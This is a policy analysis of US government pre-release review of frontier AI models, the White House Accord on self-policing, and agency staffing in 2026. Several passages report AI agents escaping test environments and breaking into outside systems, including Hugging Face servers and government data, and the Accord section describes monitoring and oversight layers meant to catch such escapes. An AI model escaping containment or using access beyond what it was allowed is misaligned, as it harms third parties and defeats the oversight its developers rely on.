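The reported definition of a covered model differs from the order's. Its phrase "national security risks" could include help with a biological weapon, whereas the order's threshold concerns only hacking. The reported definition also excludes all open-weight models, which the order does not. One person told Axios that the government was in effect telling companies they would know a new frontier model when they made one. OpenAI or Anthropic can probably manage with this definition, since officials already watch their releases closely, but it is of little use to a company that has never dealt with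 the NSA.

Axios also reports that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the review. Nolan takes this to mean the developer's own staff, in which case a company might have to stop or restrict its internal use of a model for up to 30 days. But the order asks for protection against insiders when the government has access, so the limit could apply to government employees. A limit on the developer's staff would be much more disruptive for a company whose engineers use the new model every day.

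Asking for models that are nearly ready for release lets officials test something close to what customers will get, but it leaves less time to fix problems before the planned launch and misses anything that happens during development. A review that began with a launch-ready model would have come too late to prevent an attack in July, when OpenAI models undergoing internal testing escaped their test environment and broke into servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research later found that about 700 AI agents had taken part.

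The framework has no process for companies to report such incidents publicly, according to Axios, but OpenAI published a 37-page account of the Hugging Face attack on August 26. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), which opened its lawsuit, contrasts OpenAI's disclosure with the government's silence. Outside researchers working on the problem do not know whether the federal review tests for similar behavior.

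### Reasons for secrecy, and the case against it

Officials gave almost no explanation in August for keeping the framework private. The White House official told Axios that the framework might be unclassified, but "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone." The White House did not answer Semafor's questions about its reasons. The June order does not require publication. Officials also told companies that they would hold a public event later in August to promote the framework.

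The October letter to Protect Democracy contains the government's legal grounds. Under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), agencies must release records on request unless an exemption applies. The government cites three for the framework:

- Exemption 1, for classified national security information. The letter warns that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security".
- Exemption 3, for information that another law keeps confidential, here the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015.
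- Exemption 5, for internal deliberations, legal advice and communications with the president.

The claim under Exemption 1 is hard to reconcile with the official's August remark. The official may have been speaking loosely, or the agencies may have classified all or part of the document later. Exemption 5 also fits poorly, because the policy was finished and officials had already presented it to companies, some of which had marked up a draft. National security could still justify withholding particular passages, such as a description of the hacking threshold, but the government says it cannot separate out any part of the seven pages for release.

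The government has a better case for withholding the names of trusted partners. According to the index, officials drew the names from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted. Publishing them would reveal a developer's customers to its competitors and show attackers which organizations had an unusually capable hacking tool. Neither concern applies to the criteria for getting on the list.

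In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) accepts that the government has good reason to review models before release and to classify some details. But the government can publish a threshold without revealing how it assesses models. For decades, export-control rules listed the encryption key lengths and computer speeds that triggered controls, while the government's assessment methods stayed secret. De Mooy wants officials to publish thresholds for AI too, and to set a maximum review period, after which a company could release its model unless the government invoked a specific legal power. A developer would get written reasons for an adverse decision and could appeal to another authority.

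Secrecy could also discourage companies from taking part. Semafor reports industry concern that firms left out of the briefing may not volunteer because they know too little about the terms. Large companies have lawyers and lobbyists in Washington who can ask about them. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) argues that the secrecy therefore favors established developers, and notes that officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview.

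Open-weight developers had some presence at the meetings through staff from Nvidia, which supports open models. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had met with Trump and Lutnick the week before. The framework later excluded open models, but the timing alone does not show that Huang influenced the text.

The exclusion spares those developers a review, which could help them catch up with the leaders. But some of them told Nolan that customers might come to prefer closed models that appear to have government approval. They also did not know whether they could submit a model voluntarily, or what would happen if they did.

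Nobody outside the process can check how well it works. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, a research group, points out in *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* that the public can judge neither the quality of the government's benchmarks nor whether companies meet them. A developer could advertise that its model had completed the federal review, but customers would not know what tests the model had passed or whether it could have failed. Outsiders also could not tell whether officials had kept to the 30-day limit. De Mooy reports that CAISI had by then stopped publishing its assessments too.

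### Attempts to make the government publish it

Several senators wrote to the administration in August asking for information about the framework, according to the Center for American Progress. In early September, more than two dozen organizations from the left and right asked the White House to release it (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, October 6, 2026) describes a further letter, in which two Democratic senators asked about the industry's influence on the text. Such requests put political pressure on the White House but do not legally oblige it to answer.

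On August 7, Protect Democracy sent FOIA requests to the National Cyber Director's office, the White House science office, BIS and the Treasury Department. It asked for the framework, the names of participants and the legal authority for it, but not for the classified benchmark or threshold. It also asked about GOLD EAGLE, the cybersecurity clearinghouse that the White House had launched on July 14 under the June order.

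The group wanted its request handled quickly because developers release new models every few weeks, and the records could be out of date by the time an ordinary request produced them. The Cyber Director's office did not agree to this or set a date, according to a declaration Protect Democracy (2026) filed in court. The group appealed on August 18 and sued all four agencies on September 1.

By mid-September, the government had released 132 pages, almost all of them blacked out. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) found little in them except that science adviser Michael Kratsios and Chief Technology Officer Ethan Klein had taken part in the discussions. On September 15, Protect Democracy narrowed its request to a few essential records, including the text of the framework. On October 30, the government refused to release any of those records, despite an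 agreement the two sides had reached in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the exemptions by November 6.

The refusal was still informative, because the index describes all 30 withheld records:

| Record | Date | Pages |
|---|---|---|
| The framework | July 31 | 7 |
| A draft executive order on AI security, with discussion of legal authority | May 24 | 7 |
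| 28 messages to AI developers about cleared trusted partners | June 25 to September 17 | 46 |

The government identifies the May draft as its record on the legal authority for both the framework and GOLD EAGLE. That draft dates from three days after Trump called off the first signing, and more than two months before the framework was ready. If the search was complete, these four offices had no later document setting out the legal basis for the finished procedure. That would be unsurprising for a purely voluntary program, which hardly needs special authority, but a more serious gap if officials were using the program to control who could have a model.

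The messages about trusted partners suggest that officials had some such control. The index describes these partners as "cleared" for early access, although the June order provides only for developers and the government to choose them together. The earliest message dates from the day before OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6, so officials were clearing partners five weeks before the framework existed, and they were still doing so in mid-September. De Mooy put the number of approved organizations at roughly 100 in early August.

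### Releases since the framework

Google said on July 21 that the government had received its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release, according to Forlini. This was after the GPT-5.6 episode but before the framework was finished, so companies were already giving the government early access without it.

Axios reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach the company's highest risk level for cybersecurity, one level above GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had released it by September 9, and Altman later confirmed that the company had gone through the voluntary review. His confirmation does not show how long officials had the model, which tests they ran or whether OpenAI changed anything as a result. Some of the September messages about trusted partners may concern Astra, though Bot Mutiny's account of the index does not connect them to a particular model.

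Anthropic had less freedom to stay out because its June promise of early access would apply to Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 if they materially advanced abilities relevant to national security, whether or not the company used the framework. Google could have given the government access to Gemini 4 under its May agreement with CAISI. Federal testers' access to one of these models would therefore not prove that its developer had followed the August procedure.

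Amazon's Ergo falls outside the framework under the reported definition because customers can download its weights, even though Amazon is an American company whose staff supplied the warning about Fable 5. Amazon could still have shown Ergo to CAISI voluntarily, but the framework appears to exempt the models that nobody can recall after release.

### Foreign open-weight models

The framework does even less about models such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights the Chinese developer Moonshot released in November. Moonshot has no duty to show its models to American officials, and the framework would not cover an open-weight model even if it did. According to Axios, the framework also has an explicit clause that nothing in it restricts open models after their release. Nolan points out that this exempts the models that worry Washington most, the Chinese ones that come close to the best American models.

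Formally including them would not have changed much. A voluntary procedure works on companies that want something from the U.S. government or fear its powers. Export controls could not have stopped Moonshot from publishing its own weights in China either. CAISI can test such a model once it is public, as it did with GLM-5.2, and warn people about what it can do.

Early access to American models can still help with defense. If Chinese open-weight models stay about as far behind in hacking as GLM-5.2 was, trusted partners have a few months to patch flaws before anyone can download a model with similar abilities.

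### Whether this amounts to licensing

Adam Conner, who leads technology policy at the Center for American Progress, thinks the administration has built the equivalent of a licensing system without a law. He concedes that no single step did this, but the Commerce Department pulled Anthropic's models, officials then held back GPT-5.6 before clearing its launch, and the White House wrote secret rules for later reviews. Conner thinks the administration now decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it.

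Conner also worries about favoritism. Without public rules, officials could in theory make the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democratic National Committee. They could also delay one company's model while letting through one from a competitor in which the president's family had invested. Conner does not allege that either has happened.

Some critics on the right agree with him about licensing. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the administration was creating a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" that would be more arbitrary than Biden's rules. The Foundation for American Innovation's June 26 post *What Should Be Done* (2026) had already described the June order as an involuntary licensing regime in practice.

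The administration replies that participation is voluntary and that the June order disclaims mandatory licensing. Just Security argued that the president could not have imposed licensing without a statute anyway. The law therefore requires no license, but refusing to participate may still be risky. According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, a site that publishes law-firm articles, participation is likely to become close to mandatory, because a company that stays out risks its reputation and closer national security scrutiny.

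Conner's claim about early access is well supported. Officials approved the first customers for GPT-5.6, and the index shows them clearing partners for covered models into September. He is also right that officials controlled the release dates of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, but there is much less evidence that they have controlled release dates since the framework was finished. Altman's remark about Astra shows that OpenAI went through a review, but not that it needed permission to launch.

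Conner's claim about standards goes further than the evidence. The NSA director's threshold determines which models the framework covers, and none of the leaked terms describe a score or safeguard that a covered model needs to pass. The exclusion of open-weight models also seems to let a company avoid the framework by giving its model away, which a licensing system would not normally allow. Few developers would publish the weights of their most valuable model for that reason, but the option makes "licensing" a poor description of the framework as a whole.

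The administration's reply is weakest on what happens to a company that refuses, because the head of BIS warned in July that the agency could restrict the models of developers that ignore the June order. The action against Anthropic came before the framework and followed a dispute over a jailbreak, so it is not an example of such a penalty.

"De facto licensing" therefore fairly describes how officials treated Anthropic and OpenAI in June and July, but nobody has yet shown that it describes the system that followed. The framework's text could settle part of the dispute. If a developer may launch after 30 days regardless of what the testers find, the administration's claim that the review is voluntary becomes much more credible. If the developer must wait for officials to approve the launch, Conner is right about the framework too.

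## The White House Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The August framework deals with models that are nearly ready for release, but the incidents that most alarmed the public in the summer of 2026 happened earlier in development, while companies were still testing their models. On September 29, President Trump and the leaders of six AI companies responded with the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which the companies promise to control and audit themselves. On October 4, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials, to take charge of AI policy.

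### The incidents behind the Accord

Developers test a model's hacking skills against practice targets in a closed environment. An AI agent, which can run programs and use the internet by itself, may escape that environment and attack real systems. OpenAI's models did this in July when they broke into Hugging Face's servers. Meta disclosed an incident of its own in early August. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), Anthropic had reported four cases by late September in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organizations' systems without authorization. Nextgov, a government technology news site, reported in September that OpenAI agents had accessed Census and SEC data and tried to hack an Education Department website.

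Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, calls this the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far. Some of the companies' leaders, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei, called for slower development. On September 28, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. The next day, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the hacking began.

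Trump wanted to calm the public without regulating the industry. Hours before the Accord, he promised that the government would not limit AI development or support calls for "guardrails". Senators blocked an AI bill the same day.

### What the companies promised

The Accord is a single page of text followed by a page of signatures. The signatories are Trump, Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk of xAI. The Accord brought in Meta and Nvidia, which had not announced testing agreements with CAISI by May. Microsoft has an agreement with CAISI but did not sign the Accord. Amazon did not sign either, though its founder, Jeff Bezos, met with Trump that day, according to *Read the deal* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026).

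The companies agreed to four layers of control. The table is based on Mascellino's account and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Its last column lists matters on which neither account gives terms.

| Layer | Task | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep it from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways | Which findings should stop training or a release |
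| Internal oversight team | Check that the controls work and that staff fix the problems they find | What authority the team has over product managers |
| External auditor or evaluator | Assess whether the controls work | Who qualifies, how often they look, and whether anyone outside the company sees the report |
| Independent board committee | Receive reports from the other three and make sure the company fixes problems | Whether the committee has to hold back an unsafe model |

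Suppose Heron, the model from the fictional company Larkspur, escapes from a test environment during training. Monitoring software should detect the escape and alert an engineer. If the engineer ignores the alert, the internal team should notice that nobody followed up. An outside auditor might find that this happens often because Larkspur has too few people watching the alerts. The auditor's report goes to the board committee, which can tell the chief executive to hire more people or stop the tests.

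Public companies have a similar structure for their accounts, with internal controls, internal auditors, an outside audit firm and an audit committee of the board. But federal law requires the outside audit, a federally supervised board inspects the larger audit firms, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can punish a company for false accounts. The Accord has the same internal layers but no comparable outside oversight.

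The Accord covers more than the June executive order does. It includes biological and chemical risks as well as hacking, and it applies during training, when a company can still prevent an escape like the one in July.

However, the Accord provides very little pre-release review. The published accounts of its terms mention no deadline for setting up the four layers, no threshold for models to meet and no audit that a company must complete before a launch. The auditor works for the company, not the government, and judges the controls rather than the model. Larkspur's managers could still release Heron even if the company's controls worked as designed and correctly identified the model as dangerous. The reported terms give no role to CAISI, the NSA or the August framework.

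The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and share good practices. These meetings could eventually settle some of the open points, such as how often audits should take place. The text adds that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*), but it sets no date or condition for doing so.

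### Who enforces it

The Accord reportedly names no enforcer or penalty. Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution, but a constitution sets up institutions that can overrule the people who break it. He said he would consult the industry and name someone within days to oversee the agreement. He also suggested that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise".

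A company that ignored the Accord might still lose the goodwill of officials who award contracts and issue export licenses. Anthropic faces the greatest risk, because Commerce Secretary Lutnick has reserved the right to restrict its models again if it breaks the separate promises it made in June. Those promises concern access and cooperation with the government, so failing to hire an auditor under the Accord would not clearly violate them.

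### How deception law could apply

The ban on deceptive business practices is a more formal way to enforce a voluntary promise. If a company breaks a public promise about safety, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) may be able to argue that it misled its customers.

The FTC has used this approach before. Under the Safe Harbor program, which began in 2000, American companies could volunteer to follow privacy principles when they handled Europeans' data. The FTC brought cases against companies that falsely claimed to take part or to follow the principles. In 2011, for example, it accused Google of breaking its privacy promises, including those under Safe Harbor, when Google launched the social network Buzz. Google settled and accepted an order barring further misrepresentations. A year later, Google paid $22.5 million over the FTC's allegation that it had violated the order by misleading users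 of Apple's Safari browser about tracking.

Under the FTC's 1983 policy on deception, a company's statement, omission or practice must be likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably. The misleading point must also be material, meaning likely to affect what people buy or how they use it. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone or that a particular customer lost money.

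How well this works depends on what exactly a company has said:

- **Larkspur advertises that an independent auditor has approved Heron's controls, but it never hired one.** This would be a fairly easy case. The claim is specific and false, and a hospital choosing between models would probably care about it.
- **Larkspur signs the Accord, says nothing more and has no auditor a year later.** The FTC could argue that customers took the signature as a promise. Larkspur would answer that the Accord set no deadline and that it was still looking for an auditor.
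- **Larkspur hires an auditor who does a superficial job.** The FTC would have to show that reasonable customers expected something better. That is hard when the Accord has no standard for an audit and uses words such as "robust".
- **The auditor finds a serious problem, and Larkspur releases Heron anyway without making any claim about the audit.** Larkspur has broken the spirit of the Accord, but it may not have deceived anyone. The FTC would need to argue that the company's silence was misleading because customers relied on the Accord.

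The last example is the most dangerous for the public and among the hardest to bring as a deception case.

The penalties are also limited. The FTC can order a company to stop making a false claim, but it usually cannot collect a civil fine for deception until the company violates an existing order, as Google did. By then, the model would probably be out of date.

The FTC may not want to bring such a case. Trump dismissed its two Democratic commissioners in March 2025, and a case against a signatory would undercut an agreement that he signed and praised. State attorneys general enforce similar state laws and do not answer to the president. Investors could also sue if a company lied to them about its controls, which matters more now that Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public. Attorneys general and investors would still have to prove that a particular statement was false or misleading.

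The Accord would be much easier to enforce if each company published a signed statement every year naming its auditor and confirming that all four layers were in place. Safe Harbor required companies to renew their declarations annually, which gave the FTC a specific, recent claim to check. The statement would not have to reveal details of the company's security.

### The Super Intelligence Force

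Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, reports that the group also includes Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Clayton, the director of national intelligence, shares the leadership with three other officials:

- Andrew Ferguson, whom Trump made chairman of the FTC in 2025
- Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had called Amodei a liar during the dispute over military use of Claude
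- Scott Kupor, a former venture capitalist who took over the federal government's personnel office in 2025

They report to the president and the White House chief of staff. Clark (2026), in *Trump Unveils New Super Intelligence Force After White House Accord*, describes the Force's job as leading American AI efforts, a much broader task than checking whether six companies have hired auditors. Trump had promised to name an overseer in the "coming days," and the announcement came within that period, so he may have meant the Force to fill that role. But he had spoken of a committee that would watch over the companies, and the Force also has to promote American AI. Officials with both jobs may hesitate to delay a model they want to see beat its Chinese competitors.

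The White House later established the Force formally. This made it a lasting part of the executive branch's organization, but it did not create a power to approve or stop a release, which would take a statute. The Force's members have to rely on the powers of their own offices:

| Official | Relevant power | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Clayton | Oversees the intelligence agencies, including the NSA, whose director designates covered frontier models | Designation creates no duty for a developer |
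| Michael | Influences what AI the Pentagon buys | Reaches only companies that sell to the military, directly or through contractors |
| Bessent | Helps run the voluntary review and leads the clearinghouse for software flaws | Developers may decline to take part |
| Ferguson | Knows the deception law that could apply to the Accord | Only the commission as a whole can bring an FTC case |
| Kupor | Influences federal hiring, including of technical staff | No power over AI developers |

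None of these officials runs the Commerce Department, but the Force could urge Trump to have Lutnick issue another export-control order like the one against Anthropic.

The Force's informal influence may matter more. Two White House offices and the Commerce Secretary persuaded OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 without a written order, and a developer would find it at least as hard to refuse the vice president, the Treasury secretary and the head of national intelligence. CAISI staff reportedly now answer to the White House, so officials there may also get test results sooner. A single group might give companies more consistent answers than they got in June, when several offices negotiated with them at once. It could also more easily favor one company over another, which Anthropic has reason to worry about given Michael's public quarrel with Amodei.

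The Force takes its name from an executive order, signed by Trump on the same day as the Accord, that makes "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI in official documents and communications, according to *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026). Trump also asked Congress to write the term into law.

### Whether companies can police themselves

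The administration presents the Accord as a better alternative to regulation. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that Vance praised working with AI companies rather than regulating them. Trump's adviser David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that the Accord balances regulation with the freedom to innovate, which companies also need in order to make models safer.

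The incidents are a good argument for internal controls. An agent can leave a test environment and attack an outside system before any federal official knows the test is happening. Only the company can watch its agents continuously and shut them down within minutes. OpenAI halted a rollout the day before the signing, which shows that a company will sometimes hold back a product without being ordered to.

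In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) likewise considers the companies' joint commitment with the White House a positive step toward a standard for self-regulation. But Londono thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

Critics doubt that companies will keep monitoring themselves closely when it costs them money. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, objected to putting "so much faith in self-policing" and warned that hacking incidents would have worse consequences as models improve. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argued that the risks will fall only with legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers. He said the public now bears the consequences of the companies' unsafe decisions.

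The report about OpenAI's executives supports the critics on one point. If it is accurate, people inside the company had noticed the danger, but managers could overrule them. More monitoring would not have fixed this. A board committee that heard directly from the safety team might have, if its members were willing to confront the chief executive. Zuckerberg said the boards would "independently review" the auditors' reports, but he controls a majority of Meta's shareholder votes and can replace directors who disagree with him.

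The Accord also may not change much at companies that already do these things. Rugaber and colleagues note that the signatories had already taken or promised some of the steps, as several did in the voluntary commitments of 2023. The most useful addition is probably the independent board committee, because it makes someone other than management responsible for ensuring that the company fixes what auditors find.

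Amodei called the Accord only "a start" and said that the way to address the risks was "still under discussion". Sacks treated it more as a finished achievement. Both could support the Accord while expecting different things to follow because it neither requires nor rules out a law.

### What had happened by December

The government acted quickly on its own part, announcing the Force and then formally establishing it. It has been less open about the Accord. In mid-October, the front page of its new AI website, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, featured executive orders, a science program and a student competition, but neither the Accord nor the Force. The page would have been an obvious place to tell the public how the companies were doing, though an omission from a promotional page doesn't mean that officials had dropped the Accord.

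There is little public evidence of what the six companies have done to carry out the Accord. The reported terms don't require them to announce an auditor, publish a report or say when a board committee has started work, so a company could have set up all four layers or none without outsiders knowing. Outsiders could check most easily if they knew the auditors' names and the dates of their first reviews.

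*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) is the most detailed statement from a signatory. The November essay proposes principles for AI legislation and describes steps Anthropic has voluntarily taken toward them. Amodei writes that the danger from AI depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold back a model when something looks wrong. The Accord relies on developers being willing, but Amodei proposed legislation less than two months after signing it.

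## Vacancies, staff and budgets at the reviewing agencies

A developer that gives the government access to an unreleased model with its filters off has to trust the officials who test it, secure it and report on it. Many of those officials changed in 2026. CAISI had three heads between April and July and no permanent head afterward. By late November, acting officials also ran CISA and the National Cyber Director's office.

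### CAISI in 2026

In April, the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead CAISI, then dropped him within days. Burns was still going through onboarding when the department picked someone else, according to Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, says in a letter to Lutnick that Burns lasted four days. Straight Arrow's *Third AI leader out in a year* attributes the dismissal to Burns's ties to Anthropic, which was then in a dispute with the Pentagon. That is plausible, but the department said only that it had decided to go in a different direction.

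The replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term and then spent three years at MITRE, a nonprofit research contractor (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Fall held technical meetings in Washington during the June negotiations over Anthropic's models and resigned on July 20, after three months as director. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment was always meant to be temporary. In its April statement, the Commerce Department had called Fall "the next Director" without mentioning a time limit.

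Arvind Raman, a former engineering dean at Purdue University, then became acting director. He had been sworn in as director of NIST three weeks earlier and kept that job. The department expected to name a permanent head of CAISI "in the coming weeks", but the post was still open on November 8. The department could have filled it without Senate confirmation.

In early June, before Fall left, officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the new executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarizes a *Wall Street Journal* story. CAISI was to continue testing internally. On June 26, Republican Senator Budd asked the White House to let the center publish again where possible (*CAISI Letter*, 2026). He addressed the letter to Cairncross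 and science adviser Michael Kratsios and only copied Lutnick, whose department houses CAISI.

During the pause, CAISI still published its GLM-5.2 assessment in July, the joint report on Kimi K3 six days later, and an evaluation of GLM-5.3 in September. But ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported in November that the center had stopped publishing its research. Officials may have made exceptions for Chinese models, whose weaknesses they have reason to publicize. The pause changed little for American models, since NIST had not listed an evaluation of a named American model since 2025.

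Khanna also wrote in his August 13 letter that CAISI's latest evaluations had stopped covering whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points. The administration had directed CAISI in its 2025 AI Action Plan to study this and publish the results as appropriate. The GLM-5.2 report fits Khanna's description, because CAISI says it covers the model's capabilities, security and safeguards. He asked why the center had reportedly removed documents about its testing agreements from public view, and requested answers by September 1.

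The center got its current name that autumn, after an order from Trump made "Super Intelligence" the government's term for AI. NIST's long-standing web page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), had its new title by September 30, the day after the order. Neither the new name nor the one it got in 2025 gave the center power over developers.

A change in who supervises the staff matters more. On October 12, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Six months earlier, around the time Burns arrived and left, Lutnick had reportedly invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage CAISI.

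In November, two former government officials told the Associated Press that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The center was still formally part of NIST. Less than two weeks later, Cairncross, one of the two White House officials who were supposed to manage CAISI, lost his job. A developer that wanted to dispute a test result in December might reasonably have contacted Raman, Lutnick, Kratsios or Cairncross's acting successor.

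### Ten million dollars

CAISI receives $10 million a year. In *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding*, Americans for Responsible Innovation and 25 other organizations (2026) asked Congress for more. They noted that NIST received $1.85 billion, including $55 million for AI, and that CAISI's share came out of the $55 million. CAISI therefore gets about half a percent of the budget of NIST, which Raman also has to run.

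The allocation was the same in each of the two previous fiscal years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Over that period the number of companies with testing agreements rose from none to five. Britain's AI Security Institute has roughly $80 million a year, about eight times as much.

Estimates of the funding CAISI needs are in the same range as the British budget. A former State Department official writes in Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* that $60 million a year would pay for solid operations, including regular tests of Chinese models. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican who sponsors a bill on CAISI, told a House hearing in July that it would eventually need closer to $100 million. Neither published a detailed cost breakdown, and Obernolte acknowledged it was too early to know the exact figure.

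The Associated Press calls CAISI "tiny" but doesn't give a headcount. If each employee costs $250,000 a year in pay, benefits and office expenses, its $10 million budget would cover roughly 40 people, with nothing left for computing. CAISI could have more staff if other agencies lend it people, but it would have fewer if it spends heavily on running models.

Money is only part of the problem. Kratsios told the same hearing that people who can test frontier models can easily earn more in the private sector, and that the government should recruit them for short "tours of duty". But nearly everyone with experience of building these models has worked for one of a few companies. If Burns lost the job because of past work at Anthropic, other candidates from Anthropic have good reason not to apply, and researchers at its competitors may wonder whether their company will be out of favor next.

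### The other agencies

The table gives the most recent report of who held each relevant post. Acting officials ran three of the seven offices.

| Post | Holder | Status | Latest report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director of CAISI | Arvind Raman | Acting, while also directing NIST | November 8 |
| Director of CISA | Nick Andersen | Acting | November 24 |
| National Cyber Director | Jay Clayton | Acting, while also directing national intelligence | November 24 |
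| Director of the NSA | General Joshua Rudd | Not acting | June 26 |
| Head of BIS | Jeffrey Kessler | Not acting | July |
| White House science adviser | Michael Kratsios | Not acting | October 12 |
| Treasury Secretary | Scott Bessent | Not acting | October |

CISA lost many employees to buyouts and layoffs early in Trump's second term and is now trying to replace them. In November, about 400 candidates were going through hiring or security clearance, and the agency planned at least 600 more hires (Sabin, 2026, *Trump's cyber leadership shake-up comes at a critical moment*). Those candidates cannot work on a classified benchmark until they have clearances.

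Trump's nominee to run CISA, Michael LoSapio, is the top security executive at the software company Palantir. At his confirmation hearing, he would not say who won the 2020 presidential election and denied that the Capitol was attacked on January 6, 2021. A Republican and a Democratic senator then said they would block any attempt to confirm him as part of a group of nominees, according to *Cyber Director Cairncross out as White House resets cyber leadership* (Matishak, 2026). Democrats take control of the Senate in January, so CISA may have an acting director well into 2027.

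Cairncross's departure became public on November 19. Matishak reported the next day that Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, would serve as acting director. By November 24, Sabin was reporting that Clayton was doing the job instead, pending Senate confirmation of Davies.

Clayton's appointment weakens one of the few checks in the June order. The NSA director must consult three officials before setting the threshold. In late November, two of them were serving in an acting capacity, including Clayton, who also oversees the NSA as director of national intelligence. Clayton's work did already overlap with cybersecurity, as an administration official told Sabin, but consulting him is less useful because he is the NSA director's superior.

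The White House has lost people who might have settled disputes between agencies. Susie Wiles spent eight months coordinating the departments working on AI before she left as chief of staff, according to The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy*. In June, Cairncross thought Treasury had become too involved, while Bessent's side thought Cairncross lacked urgency, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). Cairncross's head of policy, Thomas Lind, was preparing to leave, and so was Sriram Krishnan, one of the main architects of Trump's AI policy.

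A shortage of licensing staff at BIS would not prevent another order like the one against Anthropic, which Lutnick signed himself. Staff would matter more if a company applied for a license, because someone would have to judge whether foreigners could safely use the model. Kessler pointed to CAISI for the technical analysis behind the June order, so vacancies at CAISI also affect BIS, the only agency that can force a model off the market.

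The NSA does not disclose the size of its workforce, so outsiders cannot tell how many people run the classified benchmark. The agency has practical experience with these models. It was reportedly using Mythos Preview by April, and in June it helped check Anthropic's repairs to Fable 5. In November, an outage disrupted the NSA's classified communications network. Officials said they had no sign of a coordinated cyberattack, and there is no public evidence that the outage interrupted model testing.

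### How many reviews would overlap

If every developer used the full 30 days that the June order allows, several models might arrive at once. The table assumes the full window for each of the main closed models that American companies released between June and early December 2026. It leaves out open-weight models such as Amazon's Ergo, which the August framework reportedly excludes.

| Model | Release | 30-day window | Overlap |
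|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | June 9 | May 10 to June 8 | 13 days with GPT-5.6 |
| GPT-5.6 | June 26 (limited) | May 27 to June 25 | 13 days with Fable 5, 5 with 3.5 Flash Cyber |
| Google's 3.5 Flash Cyber | July 21 | June 21 to July 20 | 5 days with GPT-5.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 9 | August 10 to September 8 | At least 9 days with Opus 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September | Depends on the day | At least 9 days with Astra, possibly some with Gemini 4 |
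| Gemini 4 | October 13 | September 13 to October 12 | 3 days with Fable 5.2, possibly some with Opus 5.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | November 9 | October 10 to November 8 | 3 days with Gemini 4 |

Some of the dates are approximate. July 21 is when Google publicly discussed its cyber model, September 9 is the date by which OpenAI had released Astra, and October 13 is the date of Google's safety report on Gemini 4. If these dates are off by a few days, the lengths of the overlaps would change and the shortest overlaps could disappear.

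On these dates, every review window overlaps with at least one other, but no more than two ever overlap at once. Two reviews would have run together on 43 to 51 of the 183 days from May 10 to November 8, or about a quarter of the time, depending on when in September Anthropic released Opus 5.5. This is a low estimate because it leaves out smaller updates.

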